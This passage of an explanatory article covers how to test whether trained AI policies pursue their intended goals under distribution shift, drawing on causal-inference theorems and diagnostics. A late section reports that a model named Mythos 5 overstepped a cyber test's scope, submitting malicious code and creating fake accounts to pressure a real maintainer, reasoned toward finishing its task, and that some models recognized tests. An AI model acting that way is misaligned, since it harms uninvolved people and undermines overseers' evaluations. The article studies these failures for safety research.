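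Their own experiments support this. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, text versions of grid mazes and asked it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. When they removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

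An observer who assumed optimal behaviour would have to conclude that the model values keys. The model could instead be making mistakes, or repeating a step that usually helps in games with keys. Its moves became less accurate in larger and more cluttered mazes, which suggests that limited ability explains some of its behaviour. As one remedy, Rajcic and Søgaard discuss measuring an agent's abilities separately and comparing its behaviour with the best it could do given those abilities.

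Practical methods usually narrow the problem by starting from a fixed list of goals. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) infers an agent's goal, beliefs and preferences from its path, assuming that the agent takes a nearly shortest path to a single goal. The method can't learn goals or beliefs outside its predefined sets, so it would miss an objective that nobody thought to include, such as the maze agents' attraction to whatever showed up in the green channel.

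### The premise that we know the policy's model of the world

A goal predicts behaviour only in combination with beliefs. A robot that pursues the reward and believes the lamp determines the reward will open the same doors as a robot that pursues the lamp. The remedy depends on which robot it is, because correcting the belief would change only the first robot's behaviour.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals. We can usually guess an animal's drives, such as feeding or fleeing, and then work out its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, we are often uncertain about both goals and beliefs, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

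Decision theory doesn't remove the ambiguity. Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality, they maximize expected utility for some utility function and set of beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) points out that this doesn't show what, if anything, the agent has learned about its actual environment. The beliefs we attribute to the agent may be only a convenient description of its choices.

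Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe the agent by an internal causal model and assume that it chooses whatever maximizes expected utility according to that model. They call the agent grounded in an environment if the model correctly predicts the distribution of all variables there after each possible decision. They claim that such a model tracks the network's behaviour, but make no claim about how the network works inside.

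Grounding is plausible for an agent that has learned by trial and reward, but it is a strong assumption. The agent's model must also be right about the effects of poor decisions, which the agent learns only if it explores. At deployment, the agent must know what has changed and keep the same objective. A robot that doesn't notice someone has moved the lamp doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a language model whose objective seems to change with the prompt's format.

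### A medical agent with two possible models

Under these assumptions, Bellot and colleagues ask which decisions we can rule out in a new environment. Utility lies between 0 and 1. The preference gap of decision d over decision d* is the expected utility of d minus that of d*, according to the agent's model of the new environment. We don't know this model, but we can look for the smallest gap across all models that fit the training behaviour. If even that gap is positive, the agent will not choose d*.

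An agent is called weakly predictable if we can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one. When there are only two possible decisions, the definitions are equivalent.

The paper's main example is an agent that chooses between two treatments, A and B. A patient's blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and the utility is 1 if the patient is healthy. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure 1. Treatment A keeps half of these patients healthy, and treatment B keeps all of them healthy. Each treatment keeps a third of the other 60% healthy. The agent is grounded, so its model reproduces all these figures.

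Now the agent has to treat patients who also take another drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Treatment B seems the obvious choice, but Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the training data perfectly and disagree:

| Agent's internal model | Healthy with A | Healthy with B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second model | 80% | 40% | A |

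The models differ on the patients whose blood pressure would have been 0 without the drug. The training data include these patients' responses to each treatment at their natural blood pressure, but not how they would respond if a drug changed it.

This also gives the limits on the preference gap, by the same reasoning as for the women missing from the clinic's trial. The patients who would have had blood pressure 1 anyway contribute 0.2 to the expected utility of A and 0.4 to that of B. The gap of B over A is smallest if, in the agent's model, A keeps all of the remaining 60% healthy and B none of them. It is then 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the reverse case, the gap of A over B is smallest, at 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Both minimum gaps are negative, so we can't rule out either treatment.

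Weaker assumptions widen the range. The minimum gaps fall to about −0.55 and −0.88 if the model's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

### Theorems 1 to 3

Theorem 1 covers any case where someone sets a feature to a value z. Take the training cases in which the agent makes decision d. Let m_d be the share of them that have the value z and also the context c, meaning what the agent observes, and let u_d be the average utility in that group. Let n_d be the share in which the feature has any other value. For a grounded agent, the expected utility of d in context c then has a lower limit L_d and an upper limit H_d:

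L_d = m_d·u_d / (m_d + n_d)

H_d = (m_d·u_d + n_d) / (m_d + n_d)

The smallest possible preference gap of d over d* is L_d − H_d*. We can rule out d* if and only if this gap is positive for some other decision d. If no d satisfies this condition, no method that uses the same information can rule out d*, because for each alternative to d* there are two models that fit the training behaviour, one preferring d* and the other preferring the alternative.

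Theorem 2 extends this to an agent grounded in several environments, including ones where designers have set some of the features. We can then calculate L_d and H_d* separately, each from whichever environment gives the most informative limit. Bellot and colleagues also prove that adding such an environment never makes the limits less informative.

Theorem 3 covers the case where the agent learns that the mechanism behind some feature will change, but not how. The smallest possible gap is then −1 for every pair of decisions, so we can't rule anything out. The agent may expect the new mechanism to match blood pressures to patients in the worst possible way for one treatment and the best possible way for the other. This holds whatever the training data, even if the feature varied widely.

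Some information about the new environment can help. If the agent knows that 90% of the new patients will have blood pressure 1, but not why, another theorem shows that the gap of B over A is at least about −0.55. For the gap of A over B, the theorem gives only a lower bound of −1, which is uninformative.

### How often a feature must vary

We can use Theorem 1 to calculate how a training constant affects these predictions. The thresholds below follow from the theorem, but Bellot and colleagues don't state them.

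Suppose the agent observes no context and the value z has the same training share p under both decisions. Then m_d = p and n_d = 1 − p for both decisions, so the denominators equal 1. Writing g for u_d − u_d*, the advantage of d over d* in the training cases with value z, the smallest possible gap is

p·u_d − p·u_d* − (1 − p) = p(1 + g) − 1

We can therefore rule out d* only if

p > 1/(1 + g)

If d always succeeds and d* always fails, then g = 1 and the deployment value must occur in more than half of the training cases. If g = 0.5, it must occur in more than two thirds. In the medical example, g is 0.5 and p is only 0.4, so the formula gives 0.4 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.4, as before. If the agent ignores differences in expected utility smaller than λ, the threshold rises to (1 + λ)/(1 + g), which is 0.55 for g = 1 and λ = 0.1.

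As p approaches 0, the smallest possible gap approaches −1. So if a feature never took its deployment value in training, the agent's training performance, however good, does not constrain its choice in deployment. This result holds only as a limit, because the theorem assumes positivity.

In the two-door room, we can treat the robot's decision as a choice between the parcel's door and the other door, so that g = 1. The lamp indicated the correct door in every training room. Even if we know that the robot is grounded in those rooms and pursues the designers' reward, we can't tell which door it will open when someone moves the lamp. The robot might model the reward as determined by the parcel or by the lamp, and both models predict every training outcome correctly. A robot with exactly the intended objective could therefore behave just like the lamp policy.

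Observing more can raise the threshold. If the robot chooses between left and right and sees the parcel on the left and the lamp on the right, that context covers only half of the rooms with a wrong lamp. Theorem 1 then requires p/2 > 1 − p, so the lamp must be wrong in more than two thirds of training rooms. The threshold is higher because the theorem assumes no causal diagram, so moving the lamp might change the parcel's location. If we also know that the lamp has no effect on the parcel, and the robot's model includes this fact, the threshold returns to one half.

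These shares are far larger than the 2% of displaced coins that greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. The CoinRun experiment measured what one kind of network usually does, while the theorem allows the agent to have any model that fits, including one in which rooms where the lamp happened to be wrong differ in some hidden way from rooms where somebody moves it.

Designers can remove this possibility by moving the lamp themselves. If they set the feature to its deployment value in one environment and the agent is grounded there too, Theorem 2 applies with a share of 1. The smallest possible gap is then g, so we can rule out d* whenever g is positive. An agent that maximizes reward and knows what a misplaced lamp does will not follow it. Designers therefore don't have to move the lamp in most of the training rooms, provided that the agent's model is accurate for the rooms where they do.

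This proviso matters when such rooms are rare. Suppose designers move the lamp in 2% of rooms, and we know only that the agent's model is accurate to within 0.1 across all rooms. The model could then be wrong about every room where they moved the lamp.

Theorem 2 also helps when designers set only one of two features. Suppose we want to predict the robot's choice when the floor is blue and the lamp is wrong. In training, half the floors are blue and 70% of the lamps are wrong, independently, so the combination occurs in 35% of rooms, which is below the threshold of one half. If the robot is also grounded in rooms where the designers painted every floor blue, the combination occurs in 70% of those rooms, which is above the threshold.

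### When the agent may hold a proxy

So far, we have assumed that the agent maximizes the utility the designers recorded. That assumption is in doubt when goal misgeneralization is possible. Bellot and colleagues show that if we assume nothing about how the agent's real objective relates to the recorded utility, the smallest possible gap is again −1.

They then suppose that the medical agent pursues its own notion of health, which correlates with the designers' measure. Whenever a patient is healthy by that measure, the agent's notion agrees with probability at least 0.9, whatever the treatment and blood pressure. With the drug that sets blood pressure to 1, the limits become

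- B over A: 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64
- A over B: 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82

Without the proxy, they were −0.4 and −0.8. Bellot and colleagues take this as a sign that we could still put limits on an agent's behaviour when its objective only approximates the intended one.

However, this assumption can never rule out a decision. Each limit is a product of two probabilities minus 1, so it can't be positive, even if the agreement is perfect and everyone in training had a blood pressure of 1. The assumption covers only healthy patients, so an agent whose notion of health also included every sick patient would satisfy it and have no reason to prefer either treatment.

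We would also need to know that the proxy usually doesn't count bad outcomes as good. Suppose that, by the designers' measure, one decision always succeeds and the other always fails. If the proxy counts at least 90% of the successes and at most 10% of the failures as good, then g for the proxy is at least 0.8. By the same calculation, we could then rule out the bad decision if the deployment value occurred in more than 1/1.8 ≈ 56% of training cases.

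In the two-door room, the lamp objective agreed with the reward in every training room, in both successes and failures. The correlation was therefore perfect, but only where the lamp was right. Rooms with the deployment value had a share of 0, so the limit is still −1.

### What an agent must have learned if it adapts well

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent's model is accurate in training and ask what this implies for new environments. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead start from an agent that does well in many changed environments and ask what it must know.

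Richens and Everitt consider local interventions, which change one variable without taking account of the others, such as fixing an object's position or shifting it by a set distance. The agent is told which intervention, or which random mixture of interventions, has occurred and chooses a policy without further training. They prove that if the agent's policy is optimal for every such mixture, an observer can reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility. This holds for almost all decision tasks that meet their conditions, except those with finely tuned probabilities.

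The proof uses the mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose, for example, that a robot can't see into the room, and the parcel is naturally on the left in 70% of rooms. Someone moves it to the right in a share q of rooms, chosen at random, and tells the robot q. The parcel is now on the left in 0.7 × (1 − q) of rooms, so an optimal robot opens the left door until q reaches 2/7 and then switches to the right. An observer who sees the switch at 2/7 can calculate the natural share of parcels on the left as 0.5/(1 − 2/7) = 0.7, without looking behind the doors.

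A robot that is only nearly optimal might switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. Richens and Everitt show that the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the agent's regret when the regret is small, and that weak causal links may be lost. They also prove that, conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret after any of these changes.

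Richens and Everitt's theorem applies however the agent was built. It doesn't follow from transportability theory, which determines what causal knowledge is necessary when all our assumptions concern causal structure, because neural networks might generalize by relying on other regularities. *General agents contain world models* proves a similar result for agents that can handle many tasks, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of a random environment.

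The theorem guarantees nothing about a feature that never shifted, though, because it requires low regret under interventions on all the relevant environment variables. As long as the lamp follows the parcel, the lamp policy has no regret however often the parcel is on the left, but this doesn't show that it has learned what happens when the lamp is somewhere else. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to still have some causal knowledge, but not a complete model.

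The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce a robust agent. Training across many environments favours learning a causal model, but Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn one if the training data don't determine it, as when the lamp always follows the parcel.

A policy can also handle a new feature correctly without modelling it. The theorem assumes that the best policy depends on the distribution of the environment, but this isn't true in the ordinary two-door room. Because the robot sees the parcel, opening the parcel's door is optimal wherever the lamp hangs and whatever colour the floor is. The parcel policy therefore has no regret however either feature changes, but we can't conclude from this that it contains any information about how people hang lamps.

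The theorem also doesn't directly cover tasks where the agent's actions affect the reward by changing the environment. This excludes the mazes and CoinRun, although Richens and Everitt expect they could extend it to such tasks. The theorem assumes the utility function is known, so an observer can use it to work out what an agent knows given its goal, but not to discover whether that goal is the parcel or the lamp.

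## Which diagnostic tests carry over to trained policies

Engineers can run a policy as often as they like, so they can adapt many tests from causal inference and add some of their own. Some tests need only existing records, and their results can help engineers choose which new situations to build.

### Tests on existing records

A support check looks for situations that can occur at deployment but never occurred in training. It requires that somebody recorded the relevant features and knows roughly which values they take at deployment. For example, Zivich and colleagues showed with a single row of a table that the trial had no women.

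For a policy, engineers also have to check combinations of features. Counting pairs of values would reveal the agreement between lamp and parcel, but it can miss a dependence among three features. Suppose a room has three switches, and the third is on exactly when the first two differ. Every pair of switches can show all four combinations, yet only four of the eight combinations of all three occur. With 20 features there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, few enough for a computer to count easily.

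Support checks carry over to trained policies if engineers count the situations the agent actually encountered as well as those the environment could produce. An agent's own behavior can hold constant something that the environment allows to vary, as in Suau and colleagues' maze.

A selection diagram helps determine whether a changed mechanism can affect the reward at all, provided that every missing arrow and selection node was left out for a good reason. The method works for the environment as it does in medicine, but the path through the policy stays open for any feature the network receives as input.

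Engineers can sometimes close that path by removing the input, for example by masking the floor in the camera image. They would still have to check that the floor's colour doesn't reach the network another way, such as through blue light reflected onto the doors. Reading separation off a diagram therefore carries over with a restriction, since it can rule out a policy's dependence on a feature only if the feature has no route into the network.

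Comparing environments can reveal unstable relations, but it can't show the effect of a feature that never varied. Medical researchers may have to accept this limit, but engineers can build another environment where the feature varies, such as a set of rooms where the lamp is wrong 10% of the time, and the comparison then carries over to trained policies too.

### Placebo tests

In a placebo test, researchers look for an effect where there should be none. If they find one, something is wrong with the study. In *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe classify these tests partly by whether the researcher alters the treatment, the outcome or the population.

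As a control, testers could repaint a grey floor in the same grey. If the robot's choices change, it may be reacting to the shine of fresh paint, so a later test with blue paint wouldn't show that colour matters. DeGrave and colleagues used a similar control for X-rays, swapping random patches of the images as well as the markers.

Testers could change the outcome they measure to something the lamp can't affect, such as the robot's battery level before it enters the room. If the battery is lower before rooms with a wrong lamp, perhaps the testers ran all of those rooms late in the day. Any difference in the robot's choices could then come from the battery.

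Altering the population is the version closest to transportability. In *From sample average treatment effect to population average treatment effect*, Hartman, Grieve and colleagues (2015) derive assumptions for carrying a trial's result to a wider population, along with placebo tests for them. Researchers weight the trial's treated patients to resemble the treated patients in the target population. If the assumptions hold, both groups should have the same average outcome. For example, if Zivich and colleagues' clinic already sent every patient the list of walk-in clinics, researchers could compare the share who got tested with the share they would predict from the trial. A gap would mean that an assumption is false, but the shares could also match because two errors cancel.

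The robot's engineers could run a pilot at the deployment site. They would predict a score of 1.0 from the training results, but the lamp policy would open the correct door in only about 30 of 50 pilot rooms. A very small pilot could mislead them. The floor policy makes a mistake in 15% of rooms, so it would make no mistakes in five rooms with probability 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44.

Placebo tests that alter the treatment or the outcome carry over to trained policies unchanged. Those that alter the population must be modified, because engineers have to run the policy before they can compare anything.

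### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Bounds limit how much a policy could lose in situations that training didn't cover. They assume that engineers know how common those situations will be and how low the reward can go, and they carry over. They are also a good way to set a target for further tests. Suppose the owners need an average score of at least 0.9, the lamp will be wrong in 40% of rooms and the floor stays grey. If s is the score in rooms with a wrong lamp, the owners need

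0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × s ≥ 0.9

so s must be at least 0.75. If the floor also changes, training covers only 42% of rooms, and the average score in the other 58% must be at least 0.48/0.58 ≈ 0.83. Engineers can't calculate these scores from training data, but they can measure them by running the robot.

Medical researchers often narrow their bounds by assuming that similar patients respond similarly. The error bound that Arbour and colleagues derive is an example. It assumes that the average outcomes μ in two situations x and x′ satisfy

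|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ a‖x − x′‖^α

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations, and a and α are positive constants. In a medical study, this could mean that patients who differ by one year in age have nearly the same risk of relapse.

A trained policy can change its behaviour abruptly. If the doors are one metre apart, moving the lamp by a metre reduces the lamp policy's reward from 1 to 0. With α = 1, a would have to be at least 1 per metre, and the smoothness assumption would then allow any reward between 0 and 1 in a room where the lamp has moved to the other door. Sensitivity analysis based on smoothness therefore doesn't carry over unless engineers have evidence that the policy responds smoothly to the feature being changed.

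### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct test is to change a constant and watch how the policy behaves. Engineers need to check both that the policy ignores irrelevant features and that it tracks relevant ones.

Suppose the parcel and the lamp are both on the left and the floor is grey. The table lists the door that each policy opens after a single change.

| Change | Correct door | Parcel policy | Lamp policy | Floor policy | Robot that always goes left |
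|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the floor blue | Left | Left | Left | Random | Left |
| Move only the lamp | Left | Left | Right | Left | Left |
| Move only the parcel | Right | Right | Left | Right | Left |

The changes in the first two rows should make no difference, and the robot that always goes left passes both tests. It fails only when the parcel moves. The lamp policy passes the paint test and fails the other two.

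This ordinary experiment carries over to trained policies, where it can be repeated far more often than in medicine. Brown and Young ran more than eight million test episodes in their mazes. Engineers can also use programs to vary a language model's situation. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varies 12 factors, including whether the model has an explicit goal, whether it faces a threat to its continued operation and whether someone seems to be reviewing its actions. The researchers checked their environments by hand and with an AI coding tool, since a faulty environment could produce a false result.

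The test assumes that engineers can create the new situation and know what the policy should do in it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the first assumption is often realistic, because engineers can use simulators or learned models of an environment. They are more cautious about the second, because designers may have specified the reward badly for these rare cases.

### Scoring the same episodes twice

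To tell a wrong goal from lost competence, engineers can score each episode by both the intended and the proxy objective.

With only two doors and the lamp at the wrong one, a robot that chooses at random scores about 0.5 by both standards, while the lamp policy scores 0 for the parcel and 1 for the lamp. The probability that a robot choosing at random would open the lamp's door in at least 18 of 20 such rooms is only 0.0002. A third door, with no parcel or lamp, makes the results easier to interpret. A robot that chooses at random then scores about a third by each standard, and one that gets stuck in the doorway scores 0 by both.

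Brown and Young separately counted episodes in which the agent reached neither object, which serves the same purpose. Shah and colleagues' partner-following agent would also show two different patterns, one when it is with the anti-expert and another when the agent's view is upside down.

This test, which scores a policy against a proxy objective, has no real counterpart in medical trials because drugs don't have objectives. Researchers must think of a proxy before they can test for it. For example, if a maze agent actually seeks whatever appears in the green channel, its scores for "yellow" and "line" will both be hard to interpret. Researchers also can't tell from a high proxy score whether a robot is pursuing the lamp or has a false belief about it.

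### A test plan for the two-door room

The engineers check which kinds of room were missing from training, then set up 20 rooms of each, with the parcel on the left in half of them. They test each kind repeatedly because the robot might sometimes choose at random. They then add 300 rooms drawn from the mix they expect at deployment. The table gives the expected number of rooms in which the robot chooses the correct door.

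| Rooms | Number | Parcel policy | Lamp policy | Floor policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp wrong, floor grey | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Lamp right, floor blue | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Lamp wrong, floor blue | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Deployment mix | 300 | 300 | 180 | 255 |

The first 60 rooms are enough to distinguish the three policies. The other 300 are used to bound the failure rate of a policy that appears good. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in 300 independent rooms is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0099, so if no failures occur, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. With only 20 rooms, the bound would be about 14%.

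These limits apply only to the distribution the engineers tested. In 300 more training rooms, the lamp policy would have made no mistakes. Even in the deployment mix, only about 36 of the 300 rooms have both a wrong lamp and a floor that isn't grey. If a policy makes no mistakes in those 36, the upper limit on its failure rate in such rooms is about 8%, and that limit would apply to a building made up entirely of them.

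The number of episodes needed to test every combination of constants grows quickly as the list gets longer. Ten constants, each with one alternative value, give 10 single changes and 45 pairs of changes. Running each of these in 300 rooms would take 16,500 episodes. Testing all 1,024 combinations in 300 rooms each would take 307,200.

For a deterministic policy, engineers can test every pair of the ten constants in all four combinations of changed and unchanged using six rooms. They leave all ten constants at their training values in the first room, which covers the case where neither constant in a pair is changed. They then change each constant in a different set of three of the other five rooms. There are exactly ten such sets, one for each constant. Any two sets share at least one room, where both constants are changed, and each set contains a room that the other doesn't, where only one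 of the two is changed.

If the policy fails in one of these rooms, the engineers have to undo the changes one at a time to find the cause. The short plan can also miss a failure that a third change hides. The plan works best as a quick first search, followed by single changes to the constants that seem most likely to matter.

### Retraining and comparing seeds

To test whether a feature affected a policy through training, engineers have to retrain with that feature varied. Each training run is then a single data point, like one patient in a clinical trial, so they need more than one run for each value of the feature.

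Suppose engineers train ten robots with the lamp always over the parcel's door and ten with its position varied. Seven robots in the first group follow the lamp, and none in the second does. If varying the lamp made no difference, the probability that all seven would fall in the first group would be 0.0015. One run of each kind would give much weaker evidence. If every run had a 35% chance of producing a robot that follows the lamp, the probability that the first robot would follow it and the second would not would be 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.23.

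The test assumes the two sets of runs are otherwise alike. For a large language model, repeating a training stage many times may cost too much. Engineers can use smaller models instead, but they must then assume the larger one would respond the same way.

Training with several seeds in the same environment shows whether chance affects which objective training selects. If one run in ten produces a lamp policy, the probability that five runs produce none is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and engineers would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Disagreement between seeds is a clear warning, but agreement is weak evidence of safety, since all the runs may share a bias. Engineers should compare the trained policies in situations where the objectives lead to different behavior.

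### Looking inside the network

Engineers can also look for a feature in a network's activations, often with a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict the feature from those activations. If a probe can predict the lamp's position, the network encodes it, but the policy may not use it. Pritha and colleagues' liver scans from November 2026 are a good reason for caution.

Evidence from inside a model can help engineers choose tests. In the 2026 study of inoculation prompting, similarity between activations helped predict which prompts would revive the suppressed behaviour. Engineers could use a similar measure to rank hundreds of possible prompts and start with those that seem most likely to trigger unwanted behaviour.

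To show that a policy depends on an internal feature, engineers have to change the activations, see whether the behaviour changes, and check that the edit affects only that feature. This last check is harder inside a network than in a room. Until engineers can do it reliably, they should treat a probe's result as a reason to run a behavioural test.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI models. It asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment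 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode with more information to test whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real.

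During long tasks, a summary of the model's earlier work replaces the full record. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and reworded phrases that misleadingly presented real people as simulated. They then added clarifications that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from 0 to 16, with 25 runs for each. Another program simulated the internet, so nothing the model did could affect anyone. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

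With about four clarifications, the model began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test, but its attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate in those conditions is above about 89% with 95% confidence. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

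This is a tracking test. Whether the target is a real person should change what the model does, but it changed only what the model said when asked. The model's answers also rule out the simplest explanation for its behavior, that it couldn't tell from the summary that the maintainer was real. They don't show what it believed while working on the task. In the original incident and many of the replays, it said that the maintainer was simulated, and it became more likely to say this as the task went on.

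Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For instance, Mythos 5 took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence of a simulated person, although many human programmers use them. Every invalid argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness would probably have produced some errors in the other direction, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning" that favours whatever lets the model finish its task.

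Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they said attacking would harm a real person. The result depended partly on the question's wording, and the gap was clear in only three models when they were simply asked whether the maintainer was real.

The replay doesn't establish that this was goal misgeneralization. If every target in training was simulated, "attack whatever helps" and "attack only permitted targets" might have earned the same reward. But training might have directly rewarded reasoning that led to completed tasks, in which case the reward itself was flawed. Järviniemi and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, but they lacked the information about training needed to test it. Retraining in a sealed simulation, with real and simulated targets clearly distinguished, would provide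 better evidence.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. These two models probably held back for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 with the same aims might therefore attack more often, just as a clumsy robot might look safer than it is because it fails to reach the lamp.

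### Unlisted constants, strange inputs and recognized tests

All of these test plans provide evidence only about the constants someone listed. A pilot at the deployment site partly solves this problem, because anything that varies there can vary in the test, even if nobody listed it. If 300 randomly chosen pilot rooms produce no failures, the 1% limit covers unlisted causes as well. But a pilot can't include changes that haven't happened yet, so a 2019 pilot of Alice's assistant would not have tested it under lockdown.

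If engineers can't find or vary a constant before deployment, the policy needs a way to respond to surprises. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to research on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help, incurring a penalty each time they ask. This would help with a blue floor but might not help with a misplaced lamp, since both the lamp and the parcel would look familiar.

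Artificial tests can also create inputs that would never occur in use. A robot that fails in a room with a badly edited floor might work well on a real blue floor. Placebo edits help detect failures caused by the editing itself, and engineers can repeat a few of the most important tests in real rooms. The replay raises a similar concern because, as Järviniemi and colleagues note, developers would usually put an instruction not to attack in the prompt rather than in a summary of earlier work. The 3 attacks in 25 runs may therefore not predict how well the model follows ordinary instructions.

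Language models sometimes recognize a test, which can bias the result in either direction. A model may take actions it would avoid in reality if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, or behave better than usual if it thinks researchers are testing its alignment. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the simulated scenarios that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret.

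Opus 5.5 made no delivery attempts in 300 runs, which would put its rate below 1% if the runs were independent. But each scenario was run three times, and if those runs always agreed, the limit would be about 3%, the same as for 100 independent runs. More importantly, newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. UK AISI gave a similar caution about other tests, in which newer models refused to help with safety work less often than earlier ones.

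Being in a test is itself a constant of the test environment, present in every test run and absent from real use, so positivity fails however many runs researchers add. They can make tests more realistic and check whether behaviour changes as the signs of a test weaken, but to observe the policy outside a test, they have to monitor it in use.

In the table, "new for policies" marks tests with no close counterpart in research on patients.

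| Test | Question | Main assumptions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support check | What never varied in training? | Someone recorded the relevant features and knows the target's values | Carries over changed: count combinations and the situations the agent met |
| Separation in a selection diagram | Can a changed mechanism affect the reward? | The missing arrows and selection nodes are correct | Carries over changed: clears a feature only if it can't reach the network |
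| Comparison across environments | Which relations are unstable? | The environments differ in useful ways | Carries over changed: build environments that vary the constant |
| Placebo change or outcome | Does the test itself cause an effect? | The placebo should have no effect | Carries over |
| Placebo comparison with the target | Does the prediction match results in the target? | The pilot represents deployment | Carries over changed: requires a pilot |
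| Bounds | How bad could the untested part be? | Its share and the range of rewards are known | Carries over |
| Sensitivity analysis based on smoothness | How far can we extend a pattern? | Similar situations give similar results | Does not carry over without evidence of smoothness |
| Setting a constant to new values | Does the policy ignore and track the right features? | The change is realistic and the correct behaviour is known | Carries over, with many more repetitions |
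| Scoring by two rewards | Is the goal wrong, or has competence failed? | Someone has thought of the proxy | New for policies |
| Retraining with the feature varied | Did the constant affect what training produced? | Several runs, otherwise alike | New for policies |
| Comparing seeds | Does chance affect the learned objective? | Enough seeds, tested where the objectives differ | New for policies: agreement is weak evidence |
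| Examining representations | What does the network encode? | Probes and edits isolate the feature | New for policies: use it to choose behavioural tests |
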